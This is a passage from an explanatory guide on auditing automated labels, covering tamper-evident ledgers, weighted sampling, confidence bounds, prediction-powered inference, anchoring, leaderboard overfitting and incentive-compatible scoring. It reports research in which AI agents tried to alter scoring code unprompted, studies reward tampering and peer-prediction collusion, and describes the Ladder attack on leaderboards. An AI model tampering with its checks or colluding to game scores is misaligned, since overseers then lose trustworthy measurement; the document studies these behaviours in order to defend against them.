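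*Bounded Loops* applies a similar rule to AI agents. An agent can change its own work but not the checker's code, reference data or test settings. The checker reads the work but not the agent's account of it. If one team keeps the work and the test in the same set of files, a single change can alter both.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks that asked them to improve a machine-learning model. The agents tried to change the scoring code in about half of the runs, though nobody had told them to. None of these attempts succeeded when the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the code. The experiments used small models and three tasks, so the rate may not apply to current agents. In separate scripted attacks, protecting the scoring code didn't stop a program from reading the test data. A labeller therefore also needs limits on what it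 can read, and in particular must not see the reference labels for emails it hasn't labelled yet.

Even with separate accounts, the labeller's own software can leave something out of the record. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, one widely used coding program accidentally omitted model replies from its records in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading doesn't reliably catch faulty records. When the researchers altered a set of records, the best AI reader noticed only about half of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

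A second, independent log worked much better. The researchers placed a logging program between the agent's software and the language model, then checked its log and the agent's record against each other to find entries that were missing from the record, added to it or changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The refund company could log each email sent to the labeller and each label returned, then compare that log with the ledger.

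The second log does not protect against someone who controls both logs. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched their log exactly. A company that runs the labeller on its own computers would have no outside copy to check against.

An auditor's right to publish matters too. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same caution applies to an auditor who needs the labelling team's approval to publish results, regardless of the database permissions.

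### Storage, privacy and labels that go out of date

The ledger needs little storage. If each of the 10,000 emails led to three entries of about a kilobyte, the total would be about 30 megabytes. A second log can need more. Dai and colleagues needed to store 1.08 times the size of the records they were checking, and in practice stored 2.78 times as much because two programs rewrote their whole file at every step. Protected scoring added roughly 25% to 31% to the time of the typical run in the experiments by Atinafu and Cohen. This overhead seems acceptable for a system that issues refunds, but a team sorting its own newsletters might reasonably settle for an append-only file and a daily hash sent to a colleague.

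Privacy is a harder problem, because customers may ask the company to delete their emails and entries in the chain can't be deleted. The company can keep the emails in a separate store and put only a reference number and a hash in the ledger. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends a similar arrangement, with hashes and redacted summaries in the main record and stricter access to the full text. The company can then delete an email without breaking the chain, although nobody can check that email's label again. The company should compute each hash from the email and a random number, and delete both together, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the email's contents. The remaining entry may still count as personal data under some laws.

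Clerks also need privacy, since a manager could pressure one who overturns too many labels. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public participation in AI governance, lets people sign entries under pseudonyms for this reason. It also notes that an organisation doesn't need a public blockchain and can keep its own signed log with occasional outside timestamps.

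Some labels are true when written and become false later. A labeller might correctly record in March that one company owns another, and the owner might sell it in June. The ledger should record the date to which each claim applies, and auditors should judge the label by the facts on that date. After the sale, the team should withdraw the label with the reason "ownership changed" but still count it as correct when calculating the gate's past precision.

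A team could abuse this exception by passing off ordinary mistakes as changes in the facts. If it did so for 20 of the 50 wrong promoted labels in the refund example, promoted precision would rise from 95% to 97%. The auditor should therefore decide which reason applies, and should accept a change in the facts only with dated evidence, such as the sale announcement. Anyone deciding today whether to rely on the labels also needs a fresh check against current facts, to find out how many of those still in use are true now.

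## How audits turn a ledger into a trustworthy estimate

An intact ledger records what the labeller and the gate did, but not how often they were right. Reading all 10,000 emails to find out would defeat the purpose of automatic labelling. Clerks can instead read a random sample, and the company can use it to estimate accuracy across all the emails, as long as it knows how likely each email was to be chosen.

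### Weighting each email by its chance of selection

The ledger sorts the emails into three groups, which statisticians call strata: promoted labels, positive labels that the gate held back, and negative labels. The auditor can sample each group at its own rate. Suppose clerks read 1 in 5 of the promoted emails, 1 in 10 of the held-back positives and 1 in 25 of the negatives, or 650 emails in all.

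| Stratum | Emails | Audit probability | Emails read | Refund requests found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 190 | 950 |
| Positive, not promoted | 1,500 | 0.1 | 150 | 80 | 800 |
| Negative | 7,500 | 0.04 | 300 | 10 | 250 |

The last column comes from the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated total = sum of y ÷ π over all audited emails.

Here y is 1 if the clerk finds a refund request and 0 otherwise, and π is the email's audit probability. An audited email with π = 0.04 therefore counts as 25 emails. The estimator is right on average because each refund request is audited with probability π and then counts as 1 ÷ π, so its expected contribution is 1. These samples match the true proportions to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real sample would usually be slightly off.

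Promoted precision uses only the first row (950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%), and raw precision uses the first two (1,750 ÷ 2,500 = 70%). Recall uses all three because its denominator includes the missed requests (1,750 ÷ 2,000 = 87.5%). Without the weights, raw precision would be 77% (270 ÷ 350) and recall 96% (270 ÷ 280), because clerks read promoted emails at five times the rate of negative ones. Simulations in *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) likewise showed that weighting is crucial for valid accuracy estimates when strata have different sampling rates.

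With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for raw precision and 7 points for recall. Nearly all the uncertainty in recall comes from the negatives, where 10 emails represent 250.

### Why the audit must include negatives

Weighting can't make up for emails that had no chance of being selected for the audit. If clerks read only promoted labels, they learn that about 950 are correct, but the other 9,000 emails could contain anywhere from zero to 9,000 refund requests, so promoted recall could be anywhere from 9.5% to 100%. Auditing the held-back positives too establishes raw precision, but recall could still be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

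Only one in 30 negatives is a miss, so clerks who read negatives at random will find few misses. The company can search more efficiently by using the labeller's confidence to choose which negatives they read. Suppose 500 of the negatives have doubtful scores and contain 200 of the 250 misses. If clerks read 150 negatives with doubtful scores and 150 with confident scores, instead of 300 at random, the margin of error for recall falls from about 7 points to 4 or 5.

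*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this approach on a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with companies. Across 1,000 simulated audits, sampling by the classifier's score reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the same method for online platforms. A platform would sort the comments still visible into bins by a classifier's score, and people would read a random sample from each bin. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person decides every audited case. The refund company can therefore use the labeller's own confidence to choose sampling rates, even if it doesn't trust that confidence.

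The auditor should draw the sample only after the labels are in the ledger and an outside party holds the latest hash. A team that knew the sample in advance could label those emails with extra care.

### Confidence bounds for small samples

A gate with 20 correct labels out of 20 has a higher score than one with 950 out of 1,000, but far less evidence behind it. The usual textbook margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it is zero when p = 1, which would mean the first gate is certain to be perfect.

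The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true precision that would make the observed result reasonably likely, and its lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every label in the sample is correct, this simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84).

| Correct labels | Observed precision | 95% Wilson interval |
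|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

A gate with 950 correct labels out of 1,000 audited has a higher lower bound on its precision than a gate with 20 out of 20. A gate with no errors would need 55 audited labels to exceed the first gate's lower bound. These intervals treat the labels as a random sample of what the gate would produce in similar conditions. If clerks have read all 1,000 promoted labels, the precision of that batch is simply 95%.

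Ranking gates by the lower bound makes a gate less likely to rank first by luck on a small sample, but it doesn't penalise low recall. The strict gate described earlier, with 198 correct labels out of 200, has a lower bound of 96.4% and would still rank above the looser one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Clerks' time limits the size of an audit, while machine labels cost almost nothing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, and a large set of machine labels gives a biased one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. To estimate an average, they calculate

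average machine label on the unaudited items − average of (machine label − reference label) on the audited items.

The second term, which they call the rectifier, estimates the machine's bias so that the formula can remove it.

Suppose the refund company wants to know what share of emails ask for a refund, and clerks read 400 emails drawn at random from all 10,000. The labeller marks 25% of the unaudited emails positive. In the sample it makes 30 false alarms and misses 10 requests, so the rectifier is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%, and the estimate is 20%. The 95% margin of error is

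1.96 × √(variance of (machine label − reference label) ÷ n + variance of machine label ÷ N),

where n is the number of audited items and N the number of unaudited ones. It comes to 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 points from the clerks' labels alone. To get the same margin without machine labels, clerks would have to read about 608 emails.

The method helps when the machine's errors have a lower variance than the true labels. If 20% of emails ask for a refund, the true labels have a variance of 0.16. A labeller that is wrong about 20% of emails, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, has an error variance of 0.20, so using it would widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight that is near 0 when they are useless and near 1 when they are excellent. In the refund example, the best weight is about 0.64, and the margin falls to 2.8 points.

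A judge that sounds useful may fall below the threshold. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If people split evenly between two chatbots and the model's errors are balanced, the error variance is about 0.32, which exceeds the truth's variance of 0.25, so using all the model's labels at full weight would be worse than ignoring them. The paper's method instead uses a classifier, trained to predict where the model will agree with people, to filter the labels.

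The labeller's own labels don't improve the estimate of promoted precision, because every promoted label is "positive" and subtracting a constant doesn't reduce the variance. The company would need a score that differs between promoted labels, such as the labeller's confidence or a second judge's rating. That judge can even be part of the system, because the reference labels correct its bias. For shares of all emails, the three-stratum audit already captures most of the benefit of using the labels.

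The method requires a predictor that nobody has fitted to the audited emails, because a fitted one would look more accurate on them than on the rest. If no suitable model exists, a team can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) to train one on the same few reference labels and still get valid intervals. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this field assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. An auditor who reads more emails wherever errors turn up therefore needs one of the newer methods designed for adaptive sampling.

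Human labels are still necessary. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many a team needs for a given precision. It accepts machine ratings as a substitute only where the question is well defined and mistakes do little harm. For subjects such as safety and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Companies often try to avoid auditing by waiting to see how their decisions turn out, but that fails when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

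Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and investigates the 500 that its software flags. It finds 300 frauds, so the software's precision is 60%. It pays the other 9,500 without checking them. If 1% of those are fraudulent, the software caught 76% of all fraud, and if 5% are, it caught 39%. The insurer's records look the same either way. If the insurer then trains a new model with every unflagged claim recorded as honest, the model will learn to classify the kinds of fraud the old one missed as honest.

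The insurer can fix this by investigating a few unflagged claims at random. If it checks 2% of them, or 190 claims, each fraud it finds counts as 50. A bank that blocks suspicious payments has the opposite gap. It hears about fraud in payments it allowed but can't easily tell whether a blocked payment was genuine. It could let through a small random share of the payments it would normally block, though it would lose money on some of them and might want to do this only for small payments.

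Complaints to the refund company are selective in a similar way. A customer whose request the labeller missed will probably write again, but few people complain about a refund they didn't ask for. A team that counted only complaints as errors might report a promoted precision of nearly 100% when the true figure is 95%.

### Clerks who can see the machine's answer

An audit is also less trustworthy if clerks can see the label they are checking, because people tend to stay close to a figure or answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

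The TREC 2024 search evaluation provides some evidence. NIST's assessors graded passages under three conditions, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared the search-system rankings those grades produced with the rankings from UMBRELA's grades. The table shows the agreement as Kendall's τ, calculated for each query and then averaged.

| What the assessors saw | Queries | Agreement with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
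| All the passages, without machine grades | 27 | 0.55 |
| Only passages that UMBRELA graded above 0, without the grades | 29 | 0.62 |
| Only passages that UMBRELA graded above 0, with the grades | 30 | 0.72 |

The last two rows are the best comparison, because they differ in whether assessors knew the grade. Upadhyay and colleagues call the grade an "anchor", and the rise from 0.62 to 0.72 is what anchoring would produce. But each condition used different queries, so some of the difference may be chance. The assessors also changed many of the grades they saw, such as lowering 182 passages from 3 to 2 and raising 75 from 1 to 3. Agreement on the ranking of whole systems hardly changed, so anchoring may matter more for single labels than for comparing systems.

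The filter in the second and third conditions cut the assessors' reading by about 40%, but it also meant that passages UMBRELA graded 0 had no chance of being audited. Using the same filter in a label audit would make it impossible to find missed requests.

NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) publishes each grade with its condition and any machine grade the assessor was told. A label ledger should have a similar field so that readers can separate blind reference labels from the rest.

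The company could measure anchoring by hiding the machine's label on a random half of the audited emails. Suppose clerks overturn 5% of promoted labels when they can't see them and 3% when they can. Showing the labels would then inflate measured precision from 95% to 97%. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,500 emails in each group. A test that takes less work is to show clerks some deliberately wrong labels and count how many they accept. If clerks must see the machine's answer, they should record their own first. Answering first also made Zhou's language-model judge much harder to mislead.

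### Lessons from legal document review

Lawyers face a similar task when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over all its documents on some subject. Software sorts the documents, people review those that look relevant, and the company sets the rest aside. The other side can't see the documents that were set aside, so it has reason to ask what they contain.

In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant. For the refund emails, the discarded documents are the 7,500 negatives. If a sample of 300 contains 10 refund requests, the elusion rate is 3.3%.

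A low elusion rate can still hide poor recall. In the refund example, the rate implies 250 missed requests out of 2,000. If the labeller had found only 50 requests, the same 3.3% would mean it missed 250 out of 300, for a recall of 17%. A report should therefore convert the elusion rate into an estimated number of misses and give recall beside it. Even if clerks read 300 negatives and find no misses, there could still be about 75 missed requests among the 7,500, at 95% confidence.

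In a blind re-review, a second lawyer reads a sample of documents without knowing how the first reviewer or the software classified them. The refund company could shuffle promoted, held-back and negative emails into one queue with the labels removed, because a clerk who received only promoted emails would soon expect nearly every one to be a refund request. Two clerks should also read some of the same emails independently, because their rate of disagreement shows how much of the apparent error is ordinary difference of opinion.

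### Repeated use of one audit set

An unbiased audit set becomes biased if a team keeps consulting it. Every score reveals a little about the hidden reference labels, and the team can use that information in the next version without seeing the labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an attack on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61%, but they would be right only half the time on new examples. An honest team that keeps every change that improves its score inflates that score in a similar way, but more slowly.

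Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, five versions of a gate might get these results:

| Version | Precision on the audit set | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 91% |
| 2 | 91.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 91% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 92% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 92% |

The team learns nothing from small fluctuations, so it can't fit its next version to them. The guarantee is possible because the reported score can rise only a limited number of times, which leaves relatively few possible sequences of feedback. With n labels and k submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). When the leaderboard reports every score almost exactly, the attack produces an error that grows with √(k ÷ n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attack's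 error by 10 but the Ladder's worst-case error by only about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack. A competitor can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company should treat all the engineers on a team as one competitor.

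Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a more general tool, the reusable holdout. The team has training data that it can examine freely and a holdout set that it can query only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new labeller, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
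2. If the two are close, allowing for some random noise, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment, both sets contained 10,000 items with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to choose 500 variables, then tested the classifier on the same holdout, measured an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

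However, the guarantee requires a very large holdout. Even for modest requirements (100 queries, an error of at most 5 points, a budget of 10 and a 5% risk of failure), the paper's theorem needs about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. The budget is also a limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

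Drawing a new sample is usually simpler for a labelling team. If a clerk reads one email a minute, the 650-email audit takes about 11 hours. The team can use old audit emails for everyday development and draw new ones before each release, which also keeps the audit current as customers' emails change.

### Test questions that people can recognise

Companies that pay online workers to label data often check their work by mixing in "gold" questions, whose answers the companies already know. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that cooperating workers can identify likely gold questions because companies have a limited supply of them. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the questions flagged as gold but didn't neglect the others, so overall quality rose. Even so, if workers took more care over the gold questions they recognised,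 accuracy on gold questions would overstate accuracy on the rest.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns about small pools of repeated questions and mentions that experts can instead check selected answers after workers have given them. A random audit of a ledger works this way, so nobody can recognise the sample before the auditor draws it. A fixed set of test emails could fail in the same way as gold questions if copies of them reached the labeller's training data.

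## Which scores and promotion rules reward honest labelling

With a random audit, the company can estimate promoted precision accurately. But if the labelling team's bonus depends on that figure alone, the team still does best by promoting only a few labels that are very likely to be right. The company needs a score that rises when the team promotes a label that is probably right and falls when it promotes one that is too likely to be wrong.

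### The break-even penalty

Suppose a correct promotion earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a fixed penalty, and holding a label back earns nothing. If the company wants promotion to pay only when a label's chance of being correct is above t, the penalty should be

t ÷ (1 − t).

A label with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is zero when p = t and positive when p is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong label is 9 points. The table applies this penalty to the refund emails.

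| Change | Correct promotions | Wrong promotions | Promoted precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 95% | 500 |
| Tighten the gate | 198 | 2 | 99% | 180 |
| Promote every positive label | 1,750 | 750 | 70% | −5,000 |
| Add near-copies | 1,950 | 50 | 97.5% | 1,500 |
| Delete known errors | 950 | 20 | 97.9% | 770 |
| Loosen the definition | 970 | 30 | 97% | 700 |

Tightening the gate or promoting everything now lowers the score. The last three changes still raise it, so the company also needs the ledger rules that count near-copies once, keep withdrawn errors in the total and record the date of every change of definition.

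The right value of t depends on how much harm a wrong label does. In the earlier refund example, a wrong refund does 10 or 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, so t should be about 91% or 95%, respectively. The tight gate wins only when t is above 94%, so the company should set t before it sees the results.

The company must also estimate the score from an audit, and the score magnifies the audit's sampling error. If an audit finds 190 correct labels out of 200, precision is estimated at between 91.0% and 97.3%, and the score for the 1,000 promotions at between 100 and 730. A difference of 100 points between two gates would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

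*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same penalty for tests of language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model always does better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Scoring by precision alone has the opposite fault, because it does not penalize a system for withholding a label.

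The paper also recommends that each test state its threshold in the instructions, since a model can't judge how cautious to be without it. It suggests thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The recommendation is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment with stated thresholds.

### Scoring the recorded probability

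The break-even rule works only if the gate has an accurate probability that each label is correct. A labeller that assigns 0.95 to every email it marks positive would get all of them past a gate set at 0.9. A proper scoring rule discourages this, because a labeller gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being correct:

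- Stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.
- Stating 0.95 gives 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825.
- Stating 1 gives 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.2.

Using the absolute difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration. If a label has a 0.8 chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for stating 0.8 but only 0.2 for stating 1.

The Brier score also rewards a labeller for separating good labels from doubtful ones. Of the 2,500 positive labels, 70% are correct, so a labeller could state 0.7 for all of them, be right on average, and score 0.21. If it stated 0.95 for the 1,000 promoted labels and 0.53 for the rest, its score would improve to about 0.17, and the gate could use the stated probabilities to tell good labels from doubtful ones.

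A labeller can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a probability of 0 that it is correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. If an honest labeller's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average.

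This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 1. If the reward used that score instead, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the combined reward on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with a model trained only for correct answers. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0%, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points for the first model and 37 for the second. On six other sets of questions, the gaps grew to 21 and 46 points. A gate should therefore not rely on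 stated probabilities for a new kind of email until clerks have checked some of them.

### Labels that change their own outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the result. This assumption holds for the refund emails, because each customer had already decided what to ask for. But suppose the company labels customers as "likely to leave" and stops offering them discounts. Some may leave because the label lost them their discounts, and the label would then count as correct.

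*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. The paper gives a formula for how the forecast changes the chance of a run, and the table combines that formula with the Brier score.

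| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are honest, because each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen it. A forecast of 100% scores best, but it is inaccurate and makes a run almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from extreme forecasts that rule out some outcome.

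For yes-or-no forecasts, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if there is a known limit on how much the forecast influences the outcome. But the stakes then have to vary enormously, for example from a few cents for a forecast near 50% to millions of dollars for one near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

A more practical remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then collect new outcomes and repeat. Under suitable conditions this process converges to an honest forecast, though it may be the one that gives a 90% chance of a run. If a team also keeps whichever version scores best, that selection could bring the problem back, as the outer loop did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

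Forecasting separately for each possible action can also help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which prevents those cases. In a simple version, no single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts (many cases without distancing, few with it) can be, because neither depends on what the government decides.

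Ordinary scoring rules still don't guarantee honest forecasts of this kind, because the forecaster can influence which action the government takes and therefore which half of the forecast anyone can check. Boeken and colleagues suggest tying the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, or using an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual probabilities. For the customer labels, the company could record its action in the ledger and offer discounts to a few customers at random, whatever their labels. It would then see what happens to "likely to leave" customers with and without a discount.

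### Penalties when clerks check only some labels

The break-even penalty assumes that clerks check every promotion. Suppose they check only a share q, and the team gets credit for every label that nobody shows to be wrong. A promotion that the team knows is false then earns 1 point with probability 1 − q and loses the penalty with probability q. It doesn't pay if

penalty > (1 − q) ÷ q.

If clerks check 5% of promotions, the penalty must exceed 19. If they also miss one error in five, it must exceed 24.

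That penalty deters only promotions the team knows are false. For promotion to be worthwhile only when the team's confidence exceeds t, the penalty must be 1 ÷ (q × (1 − t)) − 1.

| Share audited | Penalty to deter known falsehoods | Penalty for a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 |
| 5% | 19 | 199 |
| 20% | 4 | 49 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 |

Such large penalties are hard on honest contractors. Suppose an outside firm earns £1 per promotion, 95% of its 1,000 promotions are correct, and clerks audit 5% of them, charging the firm £199 for each error they find. On average, the firm makes £500. But there is about a 10% chance that the clerks find five or more errors, and then the firm earns nothing or loses money. A dishonest firm might close down instead of paying.

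The company can avoid these extremes by giving no credit for unaudited labels. Each audited label then earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 9 if it is wrong, and the company multiplies the total by 20. The incentive is right on average at any audit rate, but the score is still very noisy. With 50 audited labels, a score of 500 has a margin of error of about 600, so the company should add up results over many batches before rewarding anyone.

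Another option for people and firms is a flat fee with a penalty for failing an audit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies forecasts that move an event's true probability towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and moves a quarter of the way towards whatever an expert forecasts. In Chan's model, a common proper scoring rule makes 80% the expert's best forecast. Adding a moderate audit penalty lowers that to 72%, and a larger penalty brings it closer to 70% but never exactly there. Replacing the scoring rule with a flat fee while keeping the audit penalty makes 70% the best forecast, because the expert has nothing to gain from influencing the event.

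Chan assumes that auditors are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the true probability. That is a strong assumption, since one can't tell from a single outcome whether its probability was 70% or 80%. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

A firm can estimate the cost of a penalty before it acts, but a trained model has no money to lose, so a penalty affects it only through training or through people's decisions to replace it. If training rewards every unaudited promotion, the model gets a point for most of its false labels and, very occasionally, a penalty of 19 or 199. The average reward may be right, but such rare, large penalties can make training unstable. It is safer to train only on audited labels, with a penalty of 9.

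### Decoupled approval

A system may also influence the people who grade it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the benefit of doing so. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and trains only on that rating.

Suppose a system can either work honestly, which the supervisor would rate 1, or press a button that adds 10 to every rating on the screen. Pressing the button deserves a 0, but the screen shows 10. The system currently chooses each action half the time. Ordinary training uses the ratings on the screen as rewards, so the system learns to press the button.

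With decoupled approval, the button is pressed in half of all cases, whichever action the supervisor is rating. Honest work therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing the button averages 0 + 5 = 5. Honest work scores 1 point more, just as it would without the button.

The proof assumes that the interference adds the same amount to every rating. If the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating button-pressing, then pressing it gets an average rating of 5, honest work gets 1, and the method fails. Everitt and colleagues showed that no method works against every possible kind of interference. In experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard training led to tampering, but decoupled approval did not.

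Decoupled approval could help if a labeller flooded the clerks with work until they approved more of everything. It wouldn't help if the labeller added a note saying "customer confirmed refund" to the file, because the note would make clerks more likely to approve one particular answer. Limits on write access are a better defence against the note.

### Peer prediction

Sometimes nobody can supply a reference label, for instance when a question is too hard for any available expert. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a third party predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model gives an answer, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of a third model's answer with and without having seen the first. The first model's score is

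log(probability with the answer) − log(probability without it).

Suppose half the emails in a set are refund requests and two labellers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of emails. When the first labeller says "positive", the expert raises the probability that the second will too from 50% to 82%. The score is about 0.50 if they agree and −1.02 if they don't, so it averages 0.22.

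A labeller that always outputs "positive" scores 0, because its answer doesn't help the expert predict anything. This is an advantage over the majority-vote reward, which gives full marks to a model that answers "7" to every problem.

Collusion can still defeat this scoring method. If both labellers say "positive" whenever an email has an even number of words, they always agree. Once the expert has noticed the pattern, the labellers score about 0.69 per email, three times as much as the honest pair. The paper proves that honest answers are the best stable outcome for everyone, but in its model each labeller's report depends only on its own private answer, which rules out a shared signal such as word count. The basic proof also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how answers relate. A second proof relaxes this assumption if the pool of models is large and varied.

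Shared mistakes cause the same problem without collusion. If two labellers learned from the same data that every mention of "refund" is a request, each one's errors help predict the other's, and the peer score rewards those errors. Similarly, NELL's gate accepted "persistent cookies" from two components that had learned from the same word.

Experiments with peer prediction are still encouraging. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful and retrained it with peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost truthfulness even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. A language-model judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. These tests don't show that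 peer prediction would work among labellers that share a blind spot, so a company should compare peer scores with reference labels wherever it can get them.

### Promotion only when every condition holds

If a gate combines several checks into a weighted score, a label that fails an important check can still pass by doing well on the others. For example, a claim that one company owns another might score highly for confidence, format and agreement between models even though no source supports it.

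*Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a stricter rule for evidence about financial software. Reviewers fix a list of conditions in advance, and a claim is promoted only if it passes all of them. An unknown result doesn't count as a pass, and extra successes can't make up for a failure. For a label gate, one condition could be that the lower confidence bound from its latest audit is above a set level.

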